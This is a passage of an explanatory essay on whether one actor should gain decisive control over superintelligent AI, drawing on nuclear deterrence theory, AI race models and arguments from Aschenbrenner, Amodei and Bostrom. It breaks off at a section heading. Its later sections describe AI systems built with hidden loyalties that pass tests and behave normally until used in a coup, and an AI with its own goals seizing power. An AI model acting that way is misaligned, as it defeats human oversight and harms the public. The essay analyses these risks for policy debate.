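# Whether any single actor should hold decisive control over advanced AI, and whether deterrence could prevent it

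## Decisive control over AI, and how nuclear deterrence works

Several of the world's largest technology companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive work. Some researchers and strategists expect that whoever succeeds first could gain decisive control, a lead in AI so large that its holder could overpower the weapons, computer networks and economies of every other actor, including nuclear powers. Should the rest of the world let one actor gain such control, and what could anyone do to stop it?

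Many of the answers borrow from nuclear strategy, the theory that American analysts developed in the 1950s and 1960s to explain why two states able to destroy each other might still not attack each other. The borrowing makes sense only to a reader who understands the nuclear argument, which is more complicated than the popular version suggests.

### What counts as decisive control

A commercial lead in AI gives a country leverage, but not decisive control. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal put the American share of global GPU cluster performance (a measure of the linked processors that train and run AI) at about 75 per cent in May 2025, with China second at 15 per cent. Segal points out that technology firms could cut a weaker state off from models or data in a dispute over tax or regulation. But China and much smaller countries could still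 refuse an American demand.

Ordinary military superiority also falls short of decisive control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, distinguishes "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly". A state with subnuclear dominance might use AI to wreck a rival's power grid or overwhelm its army with drones, but the rival would keep its nuclear missiles and could still use them to resist. A strategic monopoly removes even that ability and leaves rivals subject to the holder's will. Decisive control means a strategic monopoly, so a country could lead in every export market and every conventional weapon and still not have it.

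The usual candidate for decisive control is a state, alone or at the head of a coalition. A company could also hold it, since companies build the leading systems. Segal compares roughly $3.3 billion of American federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in 2024. He warns that laboratories with superintelligence could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power. The holder could also be a faction, such as a few executives or officers who decide whose orders the system follows and could turn it on their own company or government. "American control" or "company control" may therefore mean control by very few people.

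An international body could also hold decisive control. Hendrycks and colleagues mention proposals for a "CERN for AI", a consortium modeled on the European physics laboratory, and compare it with the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international authority over atomic energy. They add that policymakers have shown less interest in such a consortium than in a national project. Finally, the AI itself might end up in charge if its developers lose control of it in the rush to finish. They would then have won the race without gaining control, and that possibility complicates every argument for trying to win.

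### Chips, weights and automated research

Compute means the specialised chips on which developers train and run AI, together with the data centres and power behind them. Chips are the AI input that outsiders can count most easily. Ideas spread through conversation and data is easy to copy, whereas an advanced chip is made in a factory, quite possibly in Taiwan, shipped across borders and installed in a large data centre that uses a lot of electricity. Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips with uranium, whose control let states regulate nuclear technology, and they propose that governments monitor shipments, keep inventories and require chips that can report their location. Smugglers will evade some of these controls. Inspectors also can't learn much from a chip count about how well the owner uses the chips, but nobody can count algorithms even roughly.

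Model weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts until a system performs well. They are essentially the finished product, stored in a file. Training a leading model can occupy a huge cluster of chips for months, but a thief can copy the weights in a tiny fraction of that time without paying for the training.

Developers sometimes release a model's weights, which are then called open weights. Anyone with enough compute can run the model, alter it or remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the weights. Release doesn't distribute chips, however, so an actor with a hundred thousand chips can run far more copies of the same model than an actor with a hundred.

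People take the possibility of decisive control seriously because of intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors with no human doing the research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, which in theory would equal the labour of a million researchers. Their argument requires only a tenfold overall speedup, which would fit a decade of progress into a year and leave a rival still working at the old pace about nine years further behind. A small lead could therefore grow quickly, though it is uncertain whether research can speed up this much when it depends on running experiments with a limited supply of chips.

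### How mutual assured destruction works

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is a standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after being struck first. Deterrence depends on this ability to strike back. When two states have large nuclear arsenals, one might consider a first strike on the other's missiles and bombers, hoping to disarm it. But some of the victim's forces would survive, because they are under the sea or beneath thick concrete, and the victim would fire them at the attacker's cities. This retaliation is called a second strike. The attacker can foresee this and has nothing to gain from starting the war. The other state reasons the same way, so neither attacks.

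Large arsenals do not produce this result by themselves. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1959) argued against the then common view that it was enough for both sides to have the bomb. He directed studies of strategic air power at the RAND Corporation, a research body under contract to the US Air Force. A journalist had written that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the bombers stood at ten separate sites in very strong shelters, any given one would have about a one in a million chance of surviving. In his account, a retaliatory force must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive an order to fire, reach enemy territory, get past the defences, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. A country whose force fails at any one of these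 six steps has no deterrent, however impressive its arsenal.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling models the same idea as a game (Schelling, 1980). Each side gets 1 if there is peace and 0 if both start a war at once. If one side wins by surprise, it gains some amount and the other side loses the same amount. The table sets that amount at 1.5, an illustrative figure chosen so that winning beats peace. A surprise attack always wins unless the victim has a secure second strike, in which case it wins only one time in five and its expected value drops to 0.3. Each cell gives the payoff to the side choosing between the rows.

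| | No secure second strike, rival waits | No secure second strike, rival attacks | Secure second strike, rival waits | Secure second strike, rival attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | −1.5 | 1 | −0.3 |
| Attack | 1.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

Without a secure second strike, each side does better by attacking, whether its rival waits (1.5 instead of 1) or attacks (0 instead of −1.5). Both therefore attack and get 0, though each would have got 1 if both had waited. With a secure second strike, waiting is the better reply to a rival who waits. These payoffs overstate how well an attacker does, because they score a failed surprise attack no worse than any other war and subtract nothing for the loss of the attacker's cities.

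Each side still has reason to fear the other, because attacking remains the better reply to an attack, as the right-hand half of the table shows. Schelling calculated that a side does best to wait as long as the chance of an irrational or accidental attack by the other stays below 1 minus the expected gain from surprise. Here that threshold is 0.7, which leaves a wide margin. If the expected gain rose to 0.9, a suspicion of just over one in ten would be enough to make both sides attack. Mutual suspicion does not feed on itself below the threshold, but as soon as it is crossed, both sides attack.

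Schelling's later book *Arms and Influence* (1966) describes how mobilisation in continental Europe in 1914 relied on railways and army reserves and was dangerous to stop once it had started, so each government had reason to fear being slow. Isegoria's blog post *The worst military confrontation* (2026) reprints the passage.

Under nuclear deterrence, more weapons can be safer than fewer. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. Schelling calculates that an enemy must fire just over 200 missiles to bring a force of 200 below that level, more than 800 against a force of 400, and more than 2,400 against a force of 800. Cheating on an arms limit therefore gets harder as the permitted numbers rise. A country should also partly hope that its own search for enemy submarines fails, because an enemy whose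 submarines are safe has no reason to fire early. Schelling compared mutual deterrence to the old practice of exchanging hostages.

Stability can also exist without a balance of power. *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, a university course sheet, measures instability by multiplying the two sides' penalties for waiting. Each side's penalty is the damage it would suffer if the other struck first, minus the damage it would suffer if it struck first and the other could only retaliate. The product is zero under MAD, where neither side loses by waiting, but it is also zero under the early American nuclear monopoly. Someone who favors giving one actor decisive control over AI can therefore claim stability too. However, the formula covers only the incentive to strike first in a crisis, and leaves out what the stronger side might demand of the weaker one even if neither attacks.

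### Why two governments agreed to stay vulnerable

If the threat of retaliation keeps the peace, missile defences put it at risk, because a country with good defences might strike first and rely on them to stop whatever missiles the victim had left. On 26 May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which each promised not to build a nationwide defence. Each country could defend two areas, its capital and one missile field, with at most 100 interceptors at each (U.S. Department of State, 1972). A 1974 protocol cut the two areas to one. According to the official summary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, each side thereby left the other's retaliatory missiles free to get through.

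A second reason for limiting defences was to restrain the number and cost of weapons. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, told members of Congress in June 1972 that a limit would weaken the incentive to keep adding offensive missiles. Without a limit, each side would build more warheads to overwhelm the other's interceptors, and then more interceptors to stop the extra warheads.

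The documents in Burr (2001), *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, make the treaty look less like an application of deterrence theory. Nixon and Kissinger at first wanted a limited missile defence. In May 1969 Kissinger advised that a ban was probably not in the American interest, because it would improve the Soviet ability to retaliate and might weaken a president's resolve in a crisis. But Congress was reluctant to pay for the system, and the Soviet negotiators proved unexpectedly willing to accept a very small one. The treaty deliberately kept both sides vulnerable, but the White House accepted this partly because the defence it had wanted was becoming harder to obtain. The United States later withdrew, and the treaty lapsed on 13 June 2002, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems (ABM Treaty)*.

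Given this history, an AI lead is decisive against a nuclear power when it stops that power's whole arsenal from clearing one of Wohlstetter's six hurdles. A lead that leaves even a modest part of the arsenal usable probably isn't decisive. The routes to a strategic monopoly that Hendrycks and colleagues list are mostly ways to prevent a second strike: sensors that expose submarines in a "transparent ocean", AI that pinpoints mobile launchers, deception that leaves commanders unsure what is happening, and effective missile defence.

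### Denial, punishment and red lines

MAD is a case of deterrence by punishment, which discourages an act by threatening to harm whoever commits it. A Soviet strike on American missile bases might have destroyed most of the missiles, but the United States threatened to use the rest against Soviet cities. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail. A government that buries its missiles so deep that no attack could destroy enough of them to succeed is practising denial, whatever it plans to do with the missiles later. Countries commonly use both at once. The two can also conflict, since a missile shield that stops an enemy's attack may also stop its retaliation, which worried the negotiators of 1972. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed standoff in which rivals would sabotage any bid for AI dominance before it succeeded, relies mainly on denial.

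Either kind of threat needs a red line, a stated or understood threshold whose crossing brings a response. The members of NATO drew one in 1949 when they agreed to treat an armed attack on any of them as an attack on all. Schelling observes in *The Art of Commitment* that deterrence works on the other side's intentions, and that the hardest task is to communicate one's own, because governments have bluffed before and have also made sincere threats and then changed their minds. Unlike an army crossing a frontier, a company handing the last of its research over to machines may not be visible.

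### Four positions

Opinion on decisive control over AI divides roughly four ways. Supporters of a single holder want a chosen state, coalition or institution to gain control first, either because they think someone probably will gain it or because they think only its holder can keep dangerous AI out of other hands. Supporters of open access want developers to release their models' weights so that no one can turn a lead into control. Supporters of deterrence expect states to keep competing and would rely on the threat of sabotage to stop any of them from seeking dominance. Supporters of agreed limits want rules that bind every actor, including the strongest, and a way to check compliance. The parties to the ABM Treaty, for example, checked compliance with their own satellites and promised not to interfere with each other's.

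## The case for a single holder

Supporters of a single holder usually begin with the danger of a close race. If several governments or companies approach superintelligence at about the same time, each fears that another will get there first, so each has a reason to skip a safety test that would delay it by a month. An actor with no rival close behind would have time to run the test. After building superintelligence, it could also stop others from building systems that help them make plagues or new kinds of weapons.

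Some supporters of a single holder want it to be the United States, alone or with its allies, while others want an institution that acts for the whole world. Many people who talk about winning the AI race want only a lead, not the strategic monopoly that decisive control requires.

### A lead that buys time

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for a nation as the single holder in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he compares a lead in superintelligence to the American advantage in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years more advanced. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

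Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then matter as much as the US-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq did in the 1991 Gulf War. He thinks such a lead would let its holder find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could be used, which would amount to decisive control.

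His safety argument depends on the leading country using part of its lead to make AI safer. Developers might need to stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence recursion, he writes, or give much of their compute to alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. A country two years ahead could stop for six months and still lead by eighteen, while a country only two months ahead would fall behind its rival.

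Aschenbrenner doubts that a treaty could provide the same time. When the United States and the Soviet Union reduced their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could have overpowered the other by secretly building more, as in Schelling's missile arithmetic. An AI agreement would lack that protection. If a few months' lead is decisive, a government could break the agreement in secret and win before the others reacted.

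*Against racing to AGI* (2025) opposes this view, but first reconstructs it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches humans across all cognitive work.) The paper argues that racing adds to the risk of catastrophe and makes the opponent more likely to race too, so it may not benefit even the country that starts it.

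Aschenbrenner wants a deal with China, but only once it is clear that the United States will win. America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and a ban on spreading the most dangerous capabilities. His model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which the United States offered help with civilian nuclear power and backed the rules with its military strength. China would have little choice but to accept, and it would have to trust a promise of non-interference from a country it could no longer resist. Aschenbrenner also concedes that until the leader is far ahead, its rivals have a strong incentive to disable its data centres.

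The plan fails if the United States loses its lead. China built roughly as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, so Aschenbrenner thinks it could build larger data centres and steal the algorithms. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) includes his warning that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months unless they improved their security. Dubach checks Aschenbrenner's predictions in a blog post, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, and finds that commercial deals and looser export controls have departed from the security response he expected. If Washington will give up part of its lead for commercial reasons, it may not be willing to use the rest to proceed more cautiously.

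### An alliance of democracies

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a coalition of democracies instead of a single country. This "entente" would secure the supply chain for advanced AI, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips. It would use AI to gain military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick. The carrot would be a share in the benefits of AI for countries that supported the coalition's strategy to promote democracy. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered civilian nuclear technology abroad. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and eventually be better off accepting the same bargain and giving up the competition.

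His main worry is political. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy on its own, and he notes that AI could greatly improve propaganda and surveillance, which are major tools of autocrats. A lead would let democracies set the terms on which powerful AI arrives.

Amodei's strategy could amount to either a lead or a monopoly. He says the advantage might be "even just a temporary one", which sounds like a lead. But he also hopes democracies could turn it into a durable advantage, and a coalition whose opponents have all given up competing is not far from decisive control. In his essay against the strategy, *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark reports that some people privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China".

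Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies could be 12 to 24 months ahead of China by 2028 if they tightened export controls and stopped Chinese laboratories from copying American models. Anthropic wants this lead, but it describes the contest as ongoing and explicitly rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has won for good. It does expect the lead to reinforce itself as AI takes over more of the research. It also says that a large American advantage would improve the prospects for safety talks with China.

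The paper gives some reasons to think such a lead is possible. It cites an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent as much in 2027. The best American models were still only "at least several months" ahead. Anthropic attributes this narrow lead largely to smuggled chips, rented data centres outside China, and distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

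Anthropic also argues that Chinese laboratories take less care. Only 3 of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In an American government test, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures are a reason to prefer that American companies stay ahead, but the safety argument also requires that those companies would slow down if their lead grew, which the figures don't show. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the restrictions, since they would hold back its competitors.

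The case for a coalition is also practical. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that no single democracy, including the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone. In its financial model, a one-year delay costs an American data centre more than a doubling of electricity prices would. Allies could offer sites, power, capital and parts of the supply chain. They would also gain some leverage over the leader, because a country that supplied essential machinery could threaten to withhold it.

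### What American policy asks for

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an official body that advises Congress, has recommended what looks like a direct bid for a monopoly. Its first recommendation in the *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for racing to AGI. The proposal includes long-term federal contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies. It would also have the defence secretary assign AI a "DX" rating, the top category in a system that gives urgent national orders priority for supplies.

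The original Manhattan Project gave the United States sole possession of the atomic bomb for four years. The Commission's stated goal, however, is American "leadership" in AGI, and its recommendation does not propose to stop other countries from building it later. The recommendation adopts the race from Aschenbrenner's argument but does not propose using the lead to pause for extra safety work, which was his justification for racing.

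The White House's *AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, declares that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Donald Trump's preamble, which the Harvard Kennedy School reproduces, calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan's reason for seeking dominance is commercial and military in an ordinary sense, though the preamble's phrase alone could mean decisive control. The plan argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and collect the benefits. According to Asia Times, it lists more than 90 federal actions and says that the United States "and its allies" must win. An executive order from the same day promotes exports of American AI technology, which a government trying to keep superintelligence to itself would probably be less eager to do.

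Trump's Genesis Mission order of November 2025 also invokes the Manhattan Project, but it directs the Department of Energy to combine supercomputers and federal scientific data into a platform for AI-assisted research. None of these documents calls for the power to overcome a nuclear state. Planners in Beijing might still find it hard to assume that the aim is only to stay ahead, because a programme to do that would need many of the same chips as one to gain decisive control.

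### One authority for the world

The global version of the argument goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent threats to its own supremacy and can solve coordination problems that separate states cannot. Bostrom's 2006 article *What Is a Singleton?* gives a democratic world government, a dictatorship and a superintelligent machine as possible examples. A singleton as he defines it may or may not be good.

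Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a reason for wanting something like a single holder. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Suppose anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Almost everyone would have refrained from using one, but among billions of people there would have been a few who did not, enough to destroy civilisation. Bostrom concludes that a world with such a technology could survive only with extremely effective policing, strong global governance, or both.

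He also considers a technology that would let either of two great powers safely destroy the other by striking first. Policing individuals would not help, because the danger comes from the governments. They would be like Schelling's two sides without a secure second strike, and some authority above them would have to stop them from attacking.

The strongest reason for preferring one holder to a small number of responsible ones is that, if AI makes mass killing easy, one careless member of the group could be enough to cause a disaster. The argument depends on that condition, and Bostrom does not claim to know that a technology this dangerous is possible. He also acknowledges that the surveillance and global power needed to guard against one would be dangerous too.

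Governments seriously discussed a single authority once before, when they considered the Baruch Plan. The American financier Bernard Baruch presented it to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission in June 1946. The proposed authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, beginning with the uranium mines, and its inspectors would have access to every country. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones.

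The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban and destroy nuclear weapons and then work out the controls. Each government had good reason to distrust the other's sequence. Baruch's required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its bomb project while the United States still had a monopoly. The United States, for its part, would have had to give up its bombs under Gromyko's plan before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Moscow also refused to give up its veto. The Commission approved the American approach that December by ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

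An international AI project would have the same sequencing problem. Either the leader would have to share its systems before it could be sure that nobody was running a secret project, or the others would have to close their projects while the leader still had its systems. The leader also has the least need to offer anything when it is far ahead and has the most to offer.

Current proposals differ in how much they would forbid. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), propose an institution that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, with its member states enforcing a moratorium on everyone else. If that worked, MAGIC would be a single holder. A "CERN for AI" would be one only if governments also banned other developers. CERN pools its members' money and talent but cannot stop other countries from building particle accelerators,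 so without a ban, an AI laboratory on the same model would add a strong competitor.

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) instead draws on the satellite communications organisation founded in 1964. Its members' investment and voting power depended on how much they used the network, which at first gave the United States a majority share. This may be the easiest version for the leading country to accept, since it would share ownership without giving up most of its influence. The influence it kept would also give China less reason to join.

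### How a race reduces safety

All of these proposals assume that rivalry makes developers less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this assumption mathematically. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability *c*, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level, because the winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

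Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity, so a team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all of them have chosen the same safety level. Each then wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. The cost is ε/*n*, because the team might have won anyway and would now have a slightly more dangerous AI. The two are equal when

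*s* = μ/(*en*),

and teams take full precautions if this comes to 1 or more. With μ at 1 and complete enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which means an even chance of disaster. Five teams choose 0.2. The gain from cutting a corner is the same however many teams there are, but a team in a crowded race is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness.

If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risk. A team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. If every team knows every capability, the leader needs to consider only the runner-up, whose capability is lower by Δ. The runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's, and this stops being worthwhile once the leader's level has fallen to Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ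 is at least *e*.

The table gives the overall chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas with μ set at 1.

| What teams know | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk here. More surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that can see a close rival has a reason to hurry. If capability matters much more than corner-cutting, the risk falls, and adding teams can even lower it further. With μ at 5, enmity at 0.5 and each team aware only of its own capability, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and about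 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

The ratio Δ/*e* is close to a mathematical version of Aschenbrenner's argument, since a longer lead lets the leader take more care. But a bid for dominance could defeat its own purpose. If an American effort doubles both its lead and the enmity between the two countries, the leader is no safer than before. Amodei's carrot might do more good in this model than his stick, because a rival that expects a share of the benefits has less to fear from losing. A joint international project could reduce both the number of teams and their enmity, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge.

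The formulas assume at least two competing teams, so they don't cover a single developer. A team with no rivals would choose complete safety, since being less safe could only hurt it. But this result depends on the model's assumptions that complete safety is possible, that its only drawback is slower development, and that teams know exactly how much risk they are taking. A lone developer that misjudged the danger could still cause a disaster. The model also ends when the first AI succeeds, so it doesn't distinguish a winner who shares the benefits from one who abuses its power.

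### What later work adds

People seem to take more risks when they fear losing, at least in a laboratory game. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on a game in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but the player who made it accumulated a private risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind all contributed to unsafe choices, which appetite for risk alone could not explain. Real developers might have even less reason for restraint than these players, because an AI disaster would also harm people outside the race. The paper recommends less competitive pressure and more cooperation, which a single holder might provide,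 though other arrangements might too.

Some economic work supports reducing the number of developers, though not to one. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each can then work on both safety and capability. Dziuda, one of the researchers, suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. This would conflict with a policy that only restricts everyone's compute.

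Models in which the race continues over time pose the harder challenge to the single-holder argument. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes work by Fudenberg and Koh on two firms that share the danger of a disaster and choose how fast to advance. They can keep racing forever when the risk is low, but not when it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to pace themselves. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams are safest when they don't know even their own capability, but hiding capabilities only from rivals can raise or lower the risk. Openness probably has a clearer benefit in a continuing race, where each firm needs to see that the other is still holding back, than in a single race, where seeing a close rival is a reason to hurry. Two developers who could watch each other and agreed that the danger was high might then both slow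 down without either having to win first.

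## The case against any single holder

Even a race that ended without an accident would leave the winner with power that nobody else could resist. Much of the case against a single holder is that it might abuse this power, or make a mistake that no rival was left to correct. Opponents also worry about relying on one project for everyone's safety, and about what other governments might do to that project before it succeeded. They would worry even if the holder were a democracy or a well-meaning international laboratory.

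### An old fear in the industry

OpenAI's founders feared that a single actor would control advanced AI before the company existed. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 e-mail in which Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google already owned the AI laboratory DeepMind, and in 2016 Musk wrote that a DeepMind victory would be terrible because of the laboratory's "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*.

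By 2017 the founders had the same fear about each other. They were planning a for-profit company to pay for computing power, and Musk wanted majority ownership, full control and to be chief executive. Two of the other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote to him that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship" (the message is reproduced in Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). They said Musk was worried that Hassabis could create such a dictatorship, so it was a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could do the same. Musk had apparently said that he did not intend to keep absolute control, but they expected him to change his mind as AGI came closer. He had also told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because they thought a company on track to AGI would matter more than any individual in it.

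OpenAI (2024) says that it rejected Musk's terms because unilateral control would have gone against its mission. It published this account while Musk was suing it, so it had a reason to be selective about which messages it released. Some of them are awkward for OpenAI too, because they show that people who feared a single holder were already thinking about how to get far ahead. In July 2017, about two months before the warning to Musk, Sutskever urged the company to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". That same month, Brockman outlined a path from a non-profit to a for-profit company and eventually to a "government project".

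### Rulers who no longer need willing helpers

Dictators have always depended on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can delay an order or warn the public about it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check, because a leader whose machines can do the fighting, policing and administration would need hardly anyone's consent.

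They describe three ways this could happen. A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. The head of an AI project could build a hidden loyalty to himself into systems that the army later buys. These systems would pass their tests and behave normally until he needed them. Or, without tampering with any system, a few people could keep AI much better than everyone else's to themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons until nobody could stop them.

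A company could gain that kind of access through a fairly small lead. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other for the past couple of years. In an intelligence recursion, however, a lead of a few months could become enormous. Police and armed forces might then be able to defend themselves against the leading company's AI only by using that same AI. If it secretly obeyed the company's chief executive, the government would in effect be staffed by the chief executive's agents. The company could also keep its best systems private and use them to develop weapons that threatened even the American military. Cotra thinks this scenario depends heavily on how fast AI improves once it can do its own research.

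Keeping several companies at the same level would limit the power of each, but Cotra points out that a tighter race leaves less time for safety work. She prefers requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. An outside body would check that they did both. Linch, a commenter on the post, thinks governments are more likely to nationalise the companies, which could give a president or prime minister control over what the models are trained to want.

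Supporters of a single holder can reply that a constitutional government would be much safer than a company or a dictatorship. Aschenbrenner hopes to rely on "the wisdom of the Framers", who divided power among the branches of the American government. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, agree that American dominance would be preferable to Chinese or Russian dominance if the United States remained a liberal democracy, but they doubt that it would. The few people in charge of a decisive AI would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the public as over foreign armies. A race would also require them to build it quickly and in secret.

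The best safeguard would be AI that refuses unlawful orders, as the soldiers and officials it replaces might have done. But outsiders would need a way to confirm that it refuses, and a government that controls the legislature could make its orders lawful by changing the law.

People who used AI to seize power might not keep it. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would have to trust their AI to carry out the coup, with few people to control it. If the AI had goals of its own, it could take power for itself. An AI-enabled coup attempt therefore also increases the risk of losing control of AI.

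### Mistakes that nobody can correct

A well-meaning holder could still be wrong. Ordinary governments correct some of their mistakes because voters remove leaders, neighbouring countries do better, or their policies lead to defeat. Decisive control could end all these pressures. Even a ruler's death might change little if AI systems kept enforcing the same instructions.

*Against racing to AGI* mentions the philosopher William MacAskill's word "mistopia", meaning a future permanently worse than the one the world could have had. Such a future need not seem cruel to the people who create it. Most governments in 1800 denied women the vote, and many permitted slavery. If one of them could have imposed its values on everyone forever, it might have sincerely believed it was doing good.

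A good holder would also have to stay good. *Against racing to AGI* points out that institutions might prevent abuse for years and then fail when the leaders or the technology change. If, for illustration, the chance of an irreversible turn to tyranny were 1 per cent a year, it would be 63 per cent over a century. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, worry that early success at controlling AI would make people complacent, as they think decades without nuclear war have done.

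Supporters of a single holder can make almost the same calculation about a divided world. A divided world faces some risk of nuclear war or engineered plagues every year, and human extinction would be at least as permanent as tyranny. A single holder could also keep its decisions open to revision. A democratic world government might hold elections, and a country with a temporary lead might use that lead to make the world safer and then share power.

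Brockman and Sutskever's reply to Musk also applies here. Someone who sincerely plans to give up control may change their mind after getting it, and nobody else could enforce the promise. The argument from permanence is therefore strongest against a holder that nobody can remove, and weaker against a lead that will probably fade by itself.

### One laboratory, one point of failure

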